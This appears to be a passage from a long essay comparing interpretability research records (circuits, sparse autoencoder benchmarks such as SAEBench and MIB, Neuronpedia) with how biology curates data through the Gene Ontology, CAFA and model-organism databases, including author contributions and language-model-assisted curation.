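Establishing the number of heads also takes more interventions when a set's success rate is close to the threshold. He and colleagues show that the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two. If the threshold is 90%, a set that succeeds 92% of the time needs roughly four times as many interventions as one that succeeds 94% of the time.

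*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes the mechanism using small sets of directions, called cores, instead of a list of heads. It looks for a core at the second mention of the subject and another at the final word of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, removing only the core at the subject reduced the score to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In five other models, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama 3.1, removing the smallest core at either place left a score of at least 0.72, and the researchers had to remove both to get close to chance. With larger cores, removing one was enough in three of those five models.

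The original heads still matter in GPT-2 small, but these results weaken the idea that they are *the* circuit for the task. GPT-2 small differed from the other models in both comparisons. In He and colleagues' comparison, training could explain the difference, since the other five models shared a different training recipe. Either way, a database should file the circuit under GPT-2 small, not under the task.

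### What the benchmark measures

Nobody can test every subset of components in a large model, so researchers use faster methods that estimate how much each component matters. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare these methods, and defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, so the circuits don't depend on a dictionary. The benchmark tests each circuit on a whole set of prompts.

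Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, explain the scoring. The evaluators leave the circuit alone and give everything outside it the values it would have on a counterfactual prompt, one with a different right answer. They then measure m, the model's preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one, and calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

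Suppose the preference is 4 for the full model, −4 for an empty circuit, and 2 for the circuit being tested. The tested circuit's faithfulness is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

The evaluators repeat this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and plot the results as a curve. They compute two scores from it. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. A circuit can raise its CPR by favoring the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if it leaves out components that work against that answer. This mismatch with the full model makes CMD worse, so CMD is the better score for a record of how the model works.

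These are the best CMD scores in the November 2025 results, on test data that participants couldn't see. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Task | Model | Random circuit | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| IOI | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| ARC, easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
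| ARC, challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Their improvements on IOI were small because existing methods already scored close to zero, where lower is better. A method that does well on one model may not do well on another. One method, which scores whole paths through the model, got 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen2.5, not much better than a random circuit's 0.72.

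A low CMD is good evidence that a circuit contains the components that matter, but it isn't evidence about what they do. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" wouldn't change the score. A low CMD also can't show that a circuit is the only one that works.

The benchmark's file format is worth copying. It lists each node and edge with either a yes-or-no value or an importance score. Scores are more useful because other researchers can apply a different cut-off without repeating the analysis.

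### A record for one circuit

GO-CAM's basic unit, two things and a defined relation between them, can describe more than genes. *Semantic representation of neural circuit knowledge in Caenorhabditis elegans* uses it for circuits of nerve cells in the worm. The record below adapts it to the IOI circuit, and "to add" again marks information that someone would need to supply.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
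| Behaviour | GPT-2 small completes a sentence about two people with the indirect object's name; rule for a correct answer to add |
| Prompt set | Link to the original prompts to add; He and colleagues used 2,048 pairs |
| Components | Name-mover heads, including heads 6 and 9 in layer 9; S-inhibition heads; head 7 in layer 10, for copy suppression; complete list to add |
| Selection rule | How the researchers chose the heads, with any threshold, to add |
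| Link types | Name movers promote the indirect object; S-inhibition heads suppress the subject; evidence for each link, and whether it is direct, to add |
| Unexplained share | To add for this exact set of heads; the CMD of 0.02 belongs to other circuits |
| Interventions | Replacing three heads' activations is enough to switch the answer, but replacing one or two is not; success rates to add. Removing the core at the subject lowers the score to 0.52 |
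| Failures to generalise | Two heads are enough in five models with the same architecture; five other models have smallest cores that researchers must remove at both places |
| Rival account | Cores at two places in the sentence, in a separate linked record |

The record of an attribution graph also needs fields for the exact transcoders, both pruning settings, the replacement score after pruning, and the members of each group with a reason for including them. The database should keep the graph as it was before pruning or grouping, so that others can prune and group it differently.

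Curators could join this record to another GPT-2 small circuit wherever both include the same head, much as PomBase joins pathways at a shared protein. They would need to check that the head does the same thing in both circuits, because a head that moves names in one kind of sentence may do something else in another. To join the record to a circuit in Gemma, they would need to know which components of the two models correspond, and failures to generalise are as useful as successes for working that out.

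## Testing whether two releases can be compared

Software produces most Gene Ontology annotations, and biologists test this kind of software in a recurring competition, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA). Teams predict what proteins do, and the organisers later score the predictions against laboratory results published after the predictions were made. Interpretability researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a fixed set of benchmarks instead. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of these benchmarks are poor guides to quality and that most of the others distinguish poorly between similar SAEs.

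### Predictions first, evidence later

*An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement* (Jiang, Oron and colleagues, 2016) describes the second CAFA. In September 2013 the organisers released 100,816 protein sequences from 27 species. Teams had until January 2014 to submit terms for as many of these proteins as they chose, with a confidence score for each term. In September 2014 the organisers collected the annotations that curators had added since the deadline. They ignored electronic annotations, which may come from the same kind of software as the predictions. They could then score 126 methods on 3,681 proteins.

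The main score combines precision (the share of predicted terms that are right) and recall (the share of right terms that the method predicted):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.6, about what the best methods achieved for molecular functions. For larger biological processes, the best score was just under 0.4.

Because the answers didn't exist yet, they couldn't be in a program's training data, and developers couldn't keep adjusting a program until it suited the test set. Either could have raised a program's score if the organisers had used existing annotations.

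Jiang and colleagues also scored two simple baselines. One copies terms from proteins with similar sequences. The other, called Naïve, gives every protein the same terms, with confidence scores based on how common each term is. When predicting where in the cell a protein is found, the best methods did no better than Naïve on the main score, because a few general terms such as "organelle" and "cytoplasm" apply to so many proteins. The organisers rescored the methods on 10,000 random resamples of the proteins to estimate the uncertainty, and often couldn't statistically distinguish the best methods from each other. They left their own methods out of the ranking.

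The weakness of this design is that a correct prediction gets no credit until somebody does the experiment. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes some experiments that the organisers of the third CAFA ran themselves. They found 245 genes that the fungus *Candida albicans* needs to form a biofilm, a dense layer of cells, and only five of these were already annotated with that function. A program scored against the database alone would have got no credit for correctly naming any of the other 240. The organisers also used earlier CAFA predictions to choose fly genes to test, and found 11 new genes involved in long-term memory.

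*On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reported on the fourth CAFA after a five-year wait, which let more evidence arrive. The ranking of methods stayed stable, except for proteins that already had some annotations of the same kind at the start. A wait of a few months is therefore probably enough to rank methods on little-studied proteins, though the evidence for many correct predictions will not have arrived by then.

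CAFA has since moved to Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. *Advances in protein function prediction from the fifth CAFA challenge* reports better accuracy than in any earlier round, and Friedberg (2025), in *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*, announced $50,000 in prizes for the next one. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that evaluates programs during the three-year gaps between rounds. It stores each program in a container, a package with everything the program needs to run, and blocks its internet access so that it can't look up new annotations. The server rescores the stored programs whenever new annotations are released, about every eight weeks. If developers retrain a program, the server scores both the old and new versions.

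### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench (2025) is the standard set of tests for SAEs. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) count eight metrics in it, covering reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and disentanglement (whether separate concepts have separate latents). Chanin audited the six tests below, one of which SAEBench's developers added after the original paper. He also used reconstruction scores for comparison.

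| Test | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few latents; five datasets |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets and more careful fitting of the classifier |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents for one attribute, such as gender, corrects a classifier that confuses it with another, such as profession |
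| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others |
| Automated interpretation | How well a language model can use labels to predict when latents are active |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and leave its other facts alone |

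Most of the tests have several settings. SCR and TPP, for example, give different scores depending on whether researchers remove 2 latents or 500. The recommended number for both tests is 10.

### Running the same test five times

Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The seed affects choices within a test, such as which 1,000 latents the software picks for automated interpretation. Any variation in the SAE's score on a test was therefore noise.

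The size of this noise determines how far apart two scores must be before the gap means anything. Let s be the standard deviation across repeated runs. The difference between two independent scores varies more than either score alone, with a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s were known exactly, 95% of the differences between two equally good SAEs would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77 s. But an estimate of s from five runs is itself uncertain, so Chanin replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

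minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For automated interpretation, s was 0.004, which gives 0.016. For TPP with 50 latents removed, s was 0.021, which gives about 0.083, nearly as large as the SAE's average score of 0.094 on the test.

Suppose two groups release SAEs for the same hook point, A and B, and someone runs each test once on each SAE.

| Test | A | B | Difference | Minimum reliable difference | Result |
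|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.842 | 0.853 | 0.011 | 0.016 | Too close to call |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.083 | Too close to call |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.812 | 0.800 | 0.012 | 0.008 | A is better |

The only reliable difference in the table is A's small lead on sae-probes. B's TPP score is 60% higher than A's, but two equally good SAEs could easily differ by that much.

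Running each test three times on each SAE and comparing the averages would lower the threshold. The formula would then give 2.776 × √(2/3) × s, or about 2.27 s. (Chanin's text gives roughly 1.6 s, which doesn't match his formula.) For automated interpretation, the threshold would fall to 0.009, so B's lead of 0.011 would be large enough to count if it held up in the new runs.

These thresholds are only approximate for other SAEs. When Chanin repeated the exercise on three others, the standard deviations varied by up to about a factor of two, so a careful comparison needs its own repeated runs. Even with accurate thresholds, two equally good SAEs will appear to differ reliably on about one score in 20 by chance, so someone who checks 34 scores should expect one or two false alarms.

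### Checkpoints and close variants

A test can give nearly the same score every time and still be useless for choosing between SAEs. Chanin therefore trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and tested each at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first few thousand latents must also work as a smaller dictionary on their own.

A good metric should generally rise as an SAE trains. SCR and TPP fell during training when they were computed with 50 or more latents removed, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the recommended setting of 10 latents. The drops are a reason to doubt the metrics but not proof that they are bad, since training could conceivably make an SAE worse at separating concepts.

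Automated interpretation scores rose as they should, but they barely distinguished the four SAEs. The spread between the SAEs was 1.8 times the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and 14 times for reconstruction error.

Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds, and recorded 34 scores at several checkpoints. He then calculated how much of the variation in each score was due to the variant, the seed and the checkpoint. For SCR with 20 latents removed, the seed accounted for 68% of the variation and the variant for only 15%, so a developer who trained each variant once would mostly have measured the effect of the seed.

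The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Noise alone would produce a percentage that high less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven scores measure reconstruction or the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three are the sae-probes scores with one latent and with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

Even among these seven, the best variant depends on the score. With every seed, one variant did best on the four basic scores and another did best on sae-probes with five latents. Both results may be right, because the SAE that reconstructs activations best need not be the one that best isolates concepts. A database that combined such scores into one overall rating would hide this choice from its users.

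### Tests with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Chanin also used artificial data. SynthSAEBench-16k generates activations by adding up directions from a known set of 16,384 feature directions. Some features form hierarchies, in which a narrower feature can be active only when the broader one is. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, matched their latents one-to-one with the true directions, and used the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs as the measure of true quality. He then checked whether each test ranked the SAEs in the same order as this measure did. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

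Sparse probing with 16 latents had a correlation of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features. It was less useful near the top of the scale, because almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its recommended setting. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at its recommended setting, but −0.64 with 500 latents removed. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from 4,096 of the true directions, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR at the recommended setting. These results and the falling scores during training are good reason to follow his advice and stop using either test to rank SAEs. He couldn't check automated interpretation or RAVEL this way because they need real text or a real language model.

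In another experiment, Chanin damaged a real Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its decoder directions, so that each latent was still active at the right times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. He also made an SAE with random weights and about the same number of active latents per token.

| Test | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
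| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The most reliable of the six tests uses only the latents' values, so it can't detect even a completely scrambled decoder. Anyone who plans to steer a model with an SAE also needs a test like RAVEL. CAFA's baselines are worth copying too, because without them a reader might think 0.745 is a respectable score and not know that an SAE with random weights can achieve it.

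### Discovery scores and real effects

People often use a release to find latents related to a behaviour, then change those latents to influence the behaviour. They usually find them by scoring how closely each latent's activity tracks the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores don't, in general, determine how changing a latent will affect the behaviour.

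In a simplified version of one of their examples, two numbers in an activation are always equal on ordinary text, but the model uses only the second. A probe that reads the first number will predict the output perfectly, yet changing that number alone won't affect the output. We couldn't discover this from any amount of ordinary text, because the two numbers never differ there.

Guo and colleagues tested SAEs for four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They removed one latent at a time and compared the result with predictions from a linear probe and from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in the activation. When the removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it read only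 the last token, so it predicted no change for latents active elsewhere, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the latent that one discovery method ranked first barely affected the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Most of the gradient-based predictions were also badly off when the team steered latents at five times their maximum normal activity.

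The effect of removing a latent can also depend on who trained the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to a single word, which are among the easiest to match between SAEs. Removing one usually lowered the model's score for that word. With Llama Scope SAEs, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, but recovery was harder with Gemma Scope SAEs. SAE families differed even on the same base model, and Cho and colleagues suspect the training recipe is the cause. If A and B come from different families, a difference in ablation results may therefore reflect the SAEs more than the model.

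### Duplicates that an average hides

SAEBench's automated interpretation score gives every latent equal weight, although a few latents supply much of the activity. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and grouped latents by their share of the total activity. They gave a language model a latent's label and three passages, and asked it to rank the passages by how active the latent was on each. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This difference is small, and they found no clear difference for JumpReLU SAEs, the main type in Gemma Scope 2.

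Redundancy is probably the bigger problem. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as latents overall.

These duplicates are easy to miss because they can be active on different text. In one SAE for Pythia 160M, latent 41902 responds to "the" and latent 46571 to possessives such as "whose". In the test text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their labels would look unrelated. Yet when Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction to the model's activations, the score for the same word, "aim", rose by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). An SAE with 65,000 latents may therefore have far fewer than 65,000 distinct effects, so a larger release isn't necessarily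 more complete.

### Who does the testing

Chanin works at Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, and co-authored SAELens, SAEBench and the artificial data he used to test SAEBench. This makes his main conclusion more believable, since he had little to gain from finding fault with a benchmark he helped write. The results on artificial data need more caution, because he was in effect checking one of his benchmarks against another. Somebody else might have built the artificial features or defined true quality differently. When he varied the artificial data, SCR's correlation at its recommended setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though with only five trained SAEs for each variation.

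He has published his code and SAEs, and his average scores were close to SAEBench's official results for the SAE he compared. An outside group could check that part of the audit cheaply, because the repeated runs took about 40 hours on one high-end AI chip and about $30 in language model fees.

SAEBench also lists Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who helped build Gemma Scope 2, as authors. CAFA's rule of not ranking the organisers' methods would be awkward here, because it could exclude the largest release in the field. It would be easier to have a group with no release of its own choose the test data and run the scoring.

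### What a comparison should report

A comparison should list the random seeds used for testing separately from those used for training. Repeating a test with different seeds shows whether file A scores higher than file B. To claim that A's training method is better, researchers also need several SAEs trained with each method. The comparison should give each difference with its uncertainty and include every score the researchers looked at, even those that showed no difference.

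The baselines should include an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity, and one with shuffled decoder directions. They should also include a linear probe on the original activations, because it beat the SAE probes in Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts. Researchers should also save the testing software. SAEBench's RAVEL test stopped working with a newer version of a standard library until Chanin patched the test. Containers like those on Phan and colleagues' server would prevent this problem.

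A locked test set would be easier to arrange in interpretability than in biology. Each group would deposit its SAE and labels, with checksums, before a deadline. The organisers would then choose latents at random, collect text published after the deadline, and measure when each latent was active and what happened when they removed it. This would take hours or days instead of months. They could also run every experiment they needed, so no correct prediction would go uncredited for lack of a test. Developers could tune their SAEs to that text once the results were out, so each round would need a new test set.

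In the invented results, A is slightly better than B for detecting concepts with a few latents, but single runs can't rank them on the other two tests. With one training run each and no working intervention test, it would be too early to recommend either for steering.

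## Getting researchers to contribute and curators to stay

Release records, labels and circuit records are useful only if researchers supply the details and somebody checks them. Biologists studying flies, mice and worms had a head start because they were exchanging strains and unpublished results long before they had databases.

### Newsletters before databases

T. H. Morgan's group was already standardising flies and sending them to other laboratories in the 1920s. In March 1934 Calvin Bridges, a member of the group, and Milislav Demerec, another fly geneticist, put together the first issue of Drosophila Information Service, a newsletter made up of new mutants, techniques and short reports that fly researchers sent in. Laboratories also sent lists of their stocks, so anyone who needed a mutant could see which one kept it.

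Two notes in the second issue dealt with problems that the databases would later face. Bridges (1934), in *On naming allels*, suggested putting a gene's name in front of the names of its variants, so that "eosin" became "white-eosin". Names would then match the symbols and sort in the same order. Demerec (1934), in *Drosophila stock center at Cold Spring Harbor*, announced a centre that would supply laboratories in Europe and the eastern United States. The centre and a laboratory in Pasadena both kept copies of valuable stocks, in case either lost them.

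Contributing was voluntary, and contributions were uneven. Drosophila Information Service (1966) had a print run of 1,100 copies and stock lists covering dozens of cities. But the contents page of Drosophila Information Service (1969), number 44 in the series, refers readers to number 35 for the list for Austin, Texas, presumably because nobody there had sent a new one since. The cover of the same issue asks readers not to use the material in publications without the author's consent, which let people share unfinished work without losing the chance to publish it first.

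Worm researchers started the *Worm Breeder's Gazette* in 1975. WormBase's *Return of the Worm Breeder's Gazette* (2009) announced that the Gazette would return in electronic form and described it as informal and non-refereed. When its editors relaunched it again, they still limited articles to about one printed page (Mendel and Harris, 2016, *new version of worm breeders gazette*), so a researcher could write up a new method in an afternoon.

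### How the databases changed research

Before writing *Model Organisms*, the philosophers Leonelli and Ankeny studied four databases and their users in *Re-Thinking Organisms*. The databases were FlyBase, WormBase, Mouse Genome Informatics and The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), which serves researchers who work on *Arabidopsis*, a small cress plant. The study used archives, conferences and interviews, including interviews about worm research from 1996 to 1999 and about *Arabidopsis* from 2000 to 2009.

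All four communities had newsletters that lasted into the 1980s, but the newsletters could not keep up once the communities grew to tens of thousands of people, most of whom had never met. The databases let a biologist use worm data without having trained in a worm laboratory, and they moved decisions about names and standards from individual laboratories to small teams of curators.

Those decisions affected how biologists talked. The Gene Ontology (GO) originally had one term for the formation of eggs and sperm, "gametogenesis", with a definition written for animals. Plant biologists use the same word for an earlier stage, the growth of the structure that produces these cells. After the *Arabidopsis* database joined GO in 2001, at least three curators rewrote the definition, added a separate term for plants, and later renamed the original term "gamete generation". Leonelli and Ankeny argue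 that these revisions also changed how animal biologists used the word.

They expected evidence codes to have a similar effect. TAIR ranked experimental evidence above computer predictions, so researchers who wanted a high rank would have a reason to do the experiment. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether anyone chose experiments differently as a result.

Researchers accepted the curators' authority partly because many curators had worked in the same field's laboratories. Public funding also helped. Unlike the other fields, mouse research got much of its money from companies and medical institutions that cared about patents and about being first to publish, and mouse researchers had more trouble setting up shared collections and databases. Interpretability resembles mouse research in that companies train many of the models and dictionaries that other researchers use.

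### What gets authors to contribute

Journals can require a contribution before they publish a paper. Leonelli and Ankeny report that *Plant Physiology* required authors to send their data to the appropriate public database, using the curators' terms. *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* describes the journals that work with TAIR as asking authors for data, which sounds less strict. In 2015, 87 authors submitted 2,686 GO annotations for 98 articles, which is useful but covers few articles compared with the thousands of *Arabidopsis* papers published each year. TAIR's director thought the timing helped, because authors are most eager to publicise their work when they submit it.

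Some journals also check the data. *Updates to the Alliance of Genome Resources central infrastructure* describes work with the Genetics Society of America that lets curators correct errors with authors before publication. The second round of review at *microPublication Biology* does the same.

FlyBase instead writes to authors after publication. Its Fast-Track Your Paper form, introduced in 2009, asks them to list the genes in the paper and tick the kinds of data it contains. The form shows curators where to look, and authors who fill it in see their results in FlyBase sooner. *FlyBase: a guided tour of highlighted features* (Gramates et al., 2022) reports that about 40% of the authors FlyBase contacted filled in the form.

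Other databases have copied or adapted the idea. The table gives response rates that the databases have reported, in different years.

| Database | What authors do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| FlyBase | List genes and tick data types | About 40% |
| Saccharomyces Genome Database (baker's yeast) | Answer a few short questions | About 60% |
| WormBase | Correct a form that software has filled in | About 26% |
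| WormBase | Enter mutant traits in detail | 16% by 2017; later about 6 papers per 100 emails |
| PomBase (fission yeast) | Annotate the whole paper | 57% accept |

The baker's yeast figure comes from *Outreach and online training services at the Saccharomyces Genome Database*. Reported participation rates for WormBase's simpler form vary. *Micropublication* gives 30–40% "over the years", but *Text mining meets community curation* reports 15.4% five months after the launch of a new version, about the same as for the old form in 2019. *WormBase in 2022* reports that participation then rose from 21% to about 26% in 2021.

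Requests for detailed trait data have had lower response rates. *WormBase 2017* reports a 16% response rate from 2,282 emails. WormBase then started sending requests in large batches, and *WormBase*, a later account of the database, reports 8,144 emails and replies covering 476 papers, or roughly six papers for every 100 emails. Some of those emails were repeat requests, so the response rate per paper was somewhat higher.

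PomBase asks authors for the most work, yet it has one of the highest response rates. *Community curation in PomBase* reports a rise from 18% in 2013 to 50% in 2019, and Carme and colleagues put the rate at 57.2% in December 2025. These figures count authors who accept the task, and not all of them finish it. The fission yeast community is fairly small (its mailing list has 1,266 members), and curators discuss the annotations with authors. Knowing the curator by name may matter more to authors than having a shorter form. PomBase also features some of the papers on its site, and authors can cite their contributions in the data-management plans that funders require.

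Events can also get researchers to contribute. *Strategies for community-sourced biocuration in bioinformatics* describes eight three-hour online "annotathons" in 2024 for MIBiG, a database of the gene clusters behind natural compounds such as antibiotics. The 267 participants created 557 entries and updated 590 in an estimated 4,000 volunteer hours, or about three and a half hours per entry. A tenth of the participants made 42% of the edits, so the organisers depended on fewer than 30 people for much of the work.

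### Making small results count

A researcher who finds that a mutation has no effect may never publish the result, because it doesn't fit into a longer paper. *microPublication Biology* publishes such results as peer-reviewed articles with one figure. According to *New data and collaborations at the Saccharomyces Genome Database*, the journal also accepts successful replications, warnings about failed ones, and student projects. Each article gets a permanent identifier and goes into the relevant databases.

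microPublication's format is close to that of the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, but peer review and indexing make its articles easier to list on a CV. It charges $350 per article and waives the fee for authors who can't pay. It began with one worm article and had published more than 400 articles by the end of 2021, according to microPublication's *Newsletter* (2021). The number for any one species is still small. Fission yeast researchers, for example, published their first in 2021 and had published 53 by December 2025.

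Databases also try to give credit for work that doesn't result in a paper. WormBase's curators planned to thank contributors on the home page and considered linking each contribution to the author's ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. *Do organisms need an impact factor?* (Piekniewska, Roelandse and colleagues, 2025) used citations to trace how researchers use organisms and other shared resources. Citation counts could help a stock centre show its value if papers identify each stock precisely enough for its uses to be counted.

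### The work authors leave to curators

Even at PomBase, authors do only part of the curation. In 2025, fission yeast authors helped curate 68 papers, and PomBase's staff curated 29 on their own. Since 2012, however, authors have helped with 1,293 papers and staff have curated 3,512 on their own. Staff handle nearly all the papers published before 2012, whose authors PomBase doesn't ask to contribute. They also review every annotation that authors submit.

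Each paper now takes more work to curate. Carme and colleagues found that small-scale fission yeast studies now cover three times as many genes as in 2000 and yield twice as many annotations. WormBase had one or two curators for mutant traits, who could handle 200–300 papers a year while researchers published more than 700. Fly researchers publish over 2,400 papers a year, according to *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem*.

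Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues estimate in *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (2026) that only 100–200 people worldwide curate the biological literature full-time. These curators need to understand the experiments, know the vocabularies, and judge which findings matter to the database's users. They aim for an error rate close to zero because software copies their annotations to many other genes.

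Few biologists train for database work. Milnes and Srivastava (2024), in *Model Organism Databases are more than just repositories*, say that experimentalists use these databases almost daily but rarely see how they are built. They want database work to become part of scientific training and a recognised career. Funding cuts make this harder, and are part of the reason databases ask authors to contribute. Raciti, Coort and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging the scientific community in high-quality biocuration*, report on a workshop where 18 resources compared their methods of recruiting authors. They say that support for the databases is declining and that use of these methods is uneven.

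When a curator leaves, a database loses that person's time for reading papers and can also lose the reasons for past decisions. Someone else can look up the current definition of "gamete generation" but may not know why the curators rejected the alternatives. Databases reduce this loss by writing guidelines, recording notes on individual decisions, and keeping the same curators for many years.

### Neuronpedia's game and what replaced it

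Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the individual neurons of GPT-2 small, and became a research platform in 2024. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes an early experiment that turned labelling into a game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players explained what made a neuron active, and language models scored their explanations. The plan was to use the results to train models to explain neurons well.

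Players of Neuronpedia's game submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The game did quite well at recruiting people and getting good labels from them, but Neuronpedia closed it in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question and the team wanted to help more researchers.

Labelling by hand would not have kept up anyway. By March 2025 the site had more than 50 million explanations, about 5,000 for every one the players had written. People might still usefully check a sample of labels, particularly those on which language models disagree. But the GPT-4 comparison is from 2023, so it can't show whether players would beat current models.

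Today's contributors mostly supply dictionaries, code or tests. When Neuronpedia released its code in 2025, Lin said that collaborations had depended too heavily on the team's own engineers. Researchers could now write the technical parts themselves, but he expected the team to keep doing most of the work in the near term. People who want to share data can export it in Neuronpedia's format for the team to upload.

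The May 2026 newsletter by Lin and Chanin lists eight new SAEs. Adam Karvonen supplied four, the Qwen Scope project three and Bartosz Cywiński one, and Chanin added support for them to SAELens. Lin and Chanin also ask readers for new natural language autoencoders and for tests of them that are hard to game. They warn readers not to paste the request into an AI system and send back whatever it produces. With so few suppliers, a personal email is probably still the best way to ask for a missing seed or file version, but that would stop working if hundreds of groups were uploading SAEs.

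Machine-learning conferences put little pressure on authors to do this work. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors complete a checklist that covers the release of code and data, but in 2025 "no" was an acceptable answer. Its datasets and benchmarks track was stricter that year and required a machine-readable description in a standard format called Croissant, but a paper that introduces an SAE would usually go to the main track. ICLR, another large conference, encouraged a reproducibility statement but did not require one. None of these rules requires authors to submit a record to a shared registry. Conferences also mainly reward new methods, so a researcher who spends a month correcting old release records will probably not get a paper out of it.

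Companies have more mixed incentives. A public release can attract users, recruits and outside researchers who find faults for free. But documentation takes staff time, and findings about a commercial model may help competitors or people trying to get around its safeguards. Anthropic reached a compromise in its work on natural language autoencoders. Much of its own research with them used Claude, but the two it trained for Neuronpedia are for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download.

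### How much language models can take over

Language models could read papers and fill in records for much less than a curator costs. *Affinage* (2026) warns that a model without careful instructions reports associations as established mechanisms, and may give a different answer when run again. Recent tests in biology show how much careful instructions help.

In *GOFlowLLM*, Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen's QwQ-32B model a flowchart that GO's curators use for microRNAs, short RNA molecules that silence genes. The model answered a yes-or-no question at each step and picked out a supporting passage. It processed 6,996 articles in 58 hours and proposed 2,538 annotations from 1,785 of them. Curators checked 60 of those papers and judged the annotation correct in 52, or 87%.

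The model was less accurate than its average on one kind of conclusion. It was right in 39 of 42 cases when it concluded that a microRNA works by destabilising the gene's messenger RNA, but in only 5 of 10 when it concluded that the microRNA blocks protein production. It often misread the results of one common laboratory test.

Curators who could see the model's reasoning needed 5–10 minutes per paper, compared with about 30 without the model. At that rate, checking all 1,785 papers would take roughly 150–300 hours instead of about 890. GO does not allow unreviewed annotations from language models, so the unchecked results are on another site with a clear warning.

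*Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (Balhoff and Lapp, 2026) tested how well five models could turn descriptions of anatomy, such as the shape of a tooth, into standard terms. The models ran as agents that could read a paper, search the vocabularies and correct their own formatting errors. All five scored within the range of three trained human curators on nearly every measure. Three of the models beat two of the curators on most measures, but the most experienced curator was still clearly the best.

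The two best models cost about $0.26 and $0.43 per description, compared with an estimated $7 to $54 for a person. The model figures exclude the cost of checking the output. The answers had been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

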